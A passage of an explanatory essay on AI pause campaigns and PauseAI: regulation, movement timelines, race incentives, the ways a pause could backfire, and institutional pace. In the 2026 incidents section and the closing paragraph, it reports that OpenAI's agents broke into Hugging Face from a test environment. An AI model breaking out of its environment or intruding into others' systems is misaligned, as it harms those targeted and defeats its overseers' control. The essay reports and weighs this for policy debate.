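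Governments of large markets can also regulate any product sold there, wherever it was made. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still operates there. But rules on sales would not cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally, and such a model could be among the most dangerous.

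### Is there enough time?

Movements often need more time to win than some experts think is left before superintelligence. The table shows how long several earlier efforts took, and when a campaign that began in 2023, as PauseAI did, would win if it took as long.

| Earlier effort | Time taken | Same pace from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| European halt on new GM crops, from the first shipments | About 3 years | 2026 |
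| Treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, from the first scientific warning | 13 years | 2036 |
| British ban on the slave trade, from the founding of the abolitionists' committee | 20 years | 2043 |
| Germany's first nuclear phase-out law, from the Wyhl occupation | 27 years | 2050 |

All of these efforts succeeded, so they make the typical wait look shorter than it is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Only the European campaign was fast enough to succeed before the early end of that range. Lost data centers have delayed AI by days or weeks at most, giving campaigners very little extra time.

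It is uncertain how much time a public movement has to influence advanced AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, say human-level AI may be possible within a decade or less, but that progress could also run into limits by the end of this decade. They also think advanced AI might arrive as a series of large changes. If it does, a movement that is too late to influence the first change could still influence later ones.

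In the RAND model, waiting makes agreement harder. In a version where countries choose again each round, the threat of later retaliation can deter cheating. That threat is less effective when AGI might arrive in the next round, because the winner of the race may no longer need to fear retaliation.

### Did the incidents of 2026 open a window?

Supporters of a mass movement reply that progress is rarely steady. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest, argue in *This Is an Uprising* (2016) that a sudden event can set off a "moment of the whirlwind", in which far more people take part than a movement could normally recruit. Such moments soon pass, so groups benefit only if they already have organizers, a clear demand and somewhere to send newcomers. PauseAI hopes to be ready for one, as the German antinuclear movement was when the Fukushima accident happened.

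The AI incidents of 2026 caused a lot of alarm. By September 10, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, wrote that fears about AI were spreading rapidly. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days.

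But marches grew no faster than usual. PauseAI estimates that its protests double in size every seven months. At that rate, February's London march of 300 people would have grown to about 720 by November 21, which is within the range reported for that day's march. Few Americans named technology as their country's main problem that fall.

VandeHei and Allen suggest a possible reason when they call AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but the break-in at Hugging Face affected almost nobody's daily life. Many people who read about it were probably using the same company's chatbot without any trouble.

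Governments and companies responded to the incidents more than the public did. OpenAI paused some training, more than 70 British parliamentarians asked for safeguards, and the White House announced its voluntary accord. The incidents seem to have helped people who already had access to officials more than people trying to organize street protests. It is hard to tell whether a larger movement could have won a binding law in the same weeks. PauseAI was poorly placed to test this because it had expected its money to run out in October.

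### How slowing AI could backfire

Leicht warns that public pressure could make AI development more secretive if companies respond by keeping their best models to themselves. Barnett and colleagues suggest permanent auditors inside the companies and legal protection for whistleblowers, both of which would help outsiders learn about unreleased models. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries of those assessments to the state.

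A company that falls behind may also take more risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this in a simplified race. Two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 points on average, while two who always chose the unsafe one would earn 68 before counting the risk of losing everything. Once that risk passed about 13 percent, both would do better if they always chose the safe option, but the unsafe choice still earned more points in any single round. A boycott of one company could push it toward unsafe choices, which is a reason to demand rules that apply to all companies.

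A badly designed pause could lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended. If large training runs stopped for two years but the stock of chips tripled each year, companies would end the pause with nine times as much hardware, and better algorithms could make the leap larger. Preventing this would mean limiting chip production or even research, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' power over AI. They also say that most plans for a halt rely on technology that is not yet ready, such as chips that can enforce limits on their own use.

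Delay would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt, list slower benefits among its disadvantages. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so people may die if a campaign keeps such cars off the road.

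A pause limited to frontier training would cost less than that example suggests, because companies could keep selling existing models and making them cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if no model became more capable. Most of the benefits of today's AI would still spread, but it would also affect more jobs and help more criminals.

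### Who sets the pace?

Forecasts of AI usually leave out social movements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI for this omission. These scenarios describe how each change makes the next one worse, but barely cover the possibility that people might organize to stop it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks AI is likely to divide societies between people whose income depends on it and people it has displaced.

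Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before superintelligence exists, so a forecast that frightens enough people might prevent what it predicts.

Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. But he gives no probabilities, and some of the movements he cites, such as the Luddites, lost. He also accepts that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. His argument gives more reason to think the future is hard to predict than to think protesters will win.

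Kapoor and colleagues think institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. A drug designed by AI in a week still has to go through years of trials, and a hospital or court may take longer still to change how it works. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the group published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Kapoor and colleagues say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its executives in assuming that the capabilities of AI models decide everything. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient to misuse and accidents than concentrate on slowing the models down.

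If they are right, losing the race by a few months would matter less, because the country that builds a system first may not be the first to use it well. Unions, regulators and professional bodies would also have more influence than the race model suggests, because they help decide where AI is used. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

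Slow adoption is less reassuring when systems can act before anyone decides to adopt them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before any hospital, court or regulator had approved their use. Institutions can slow the spread of a product, but only the developer, or a government that can inspect the developer's work, can stop an accident during training.
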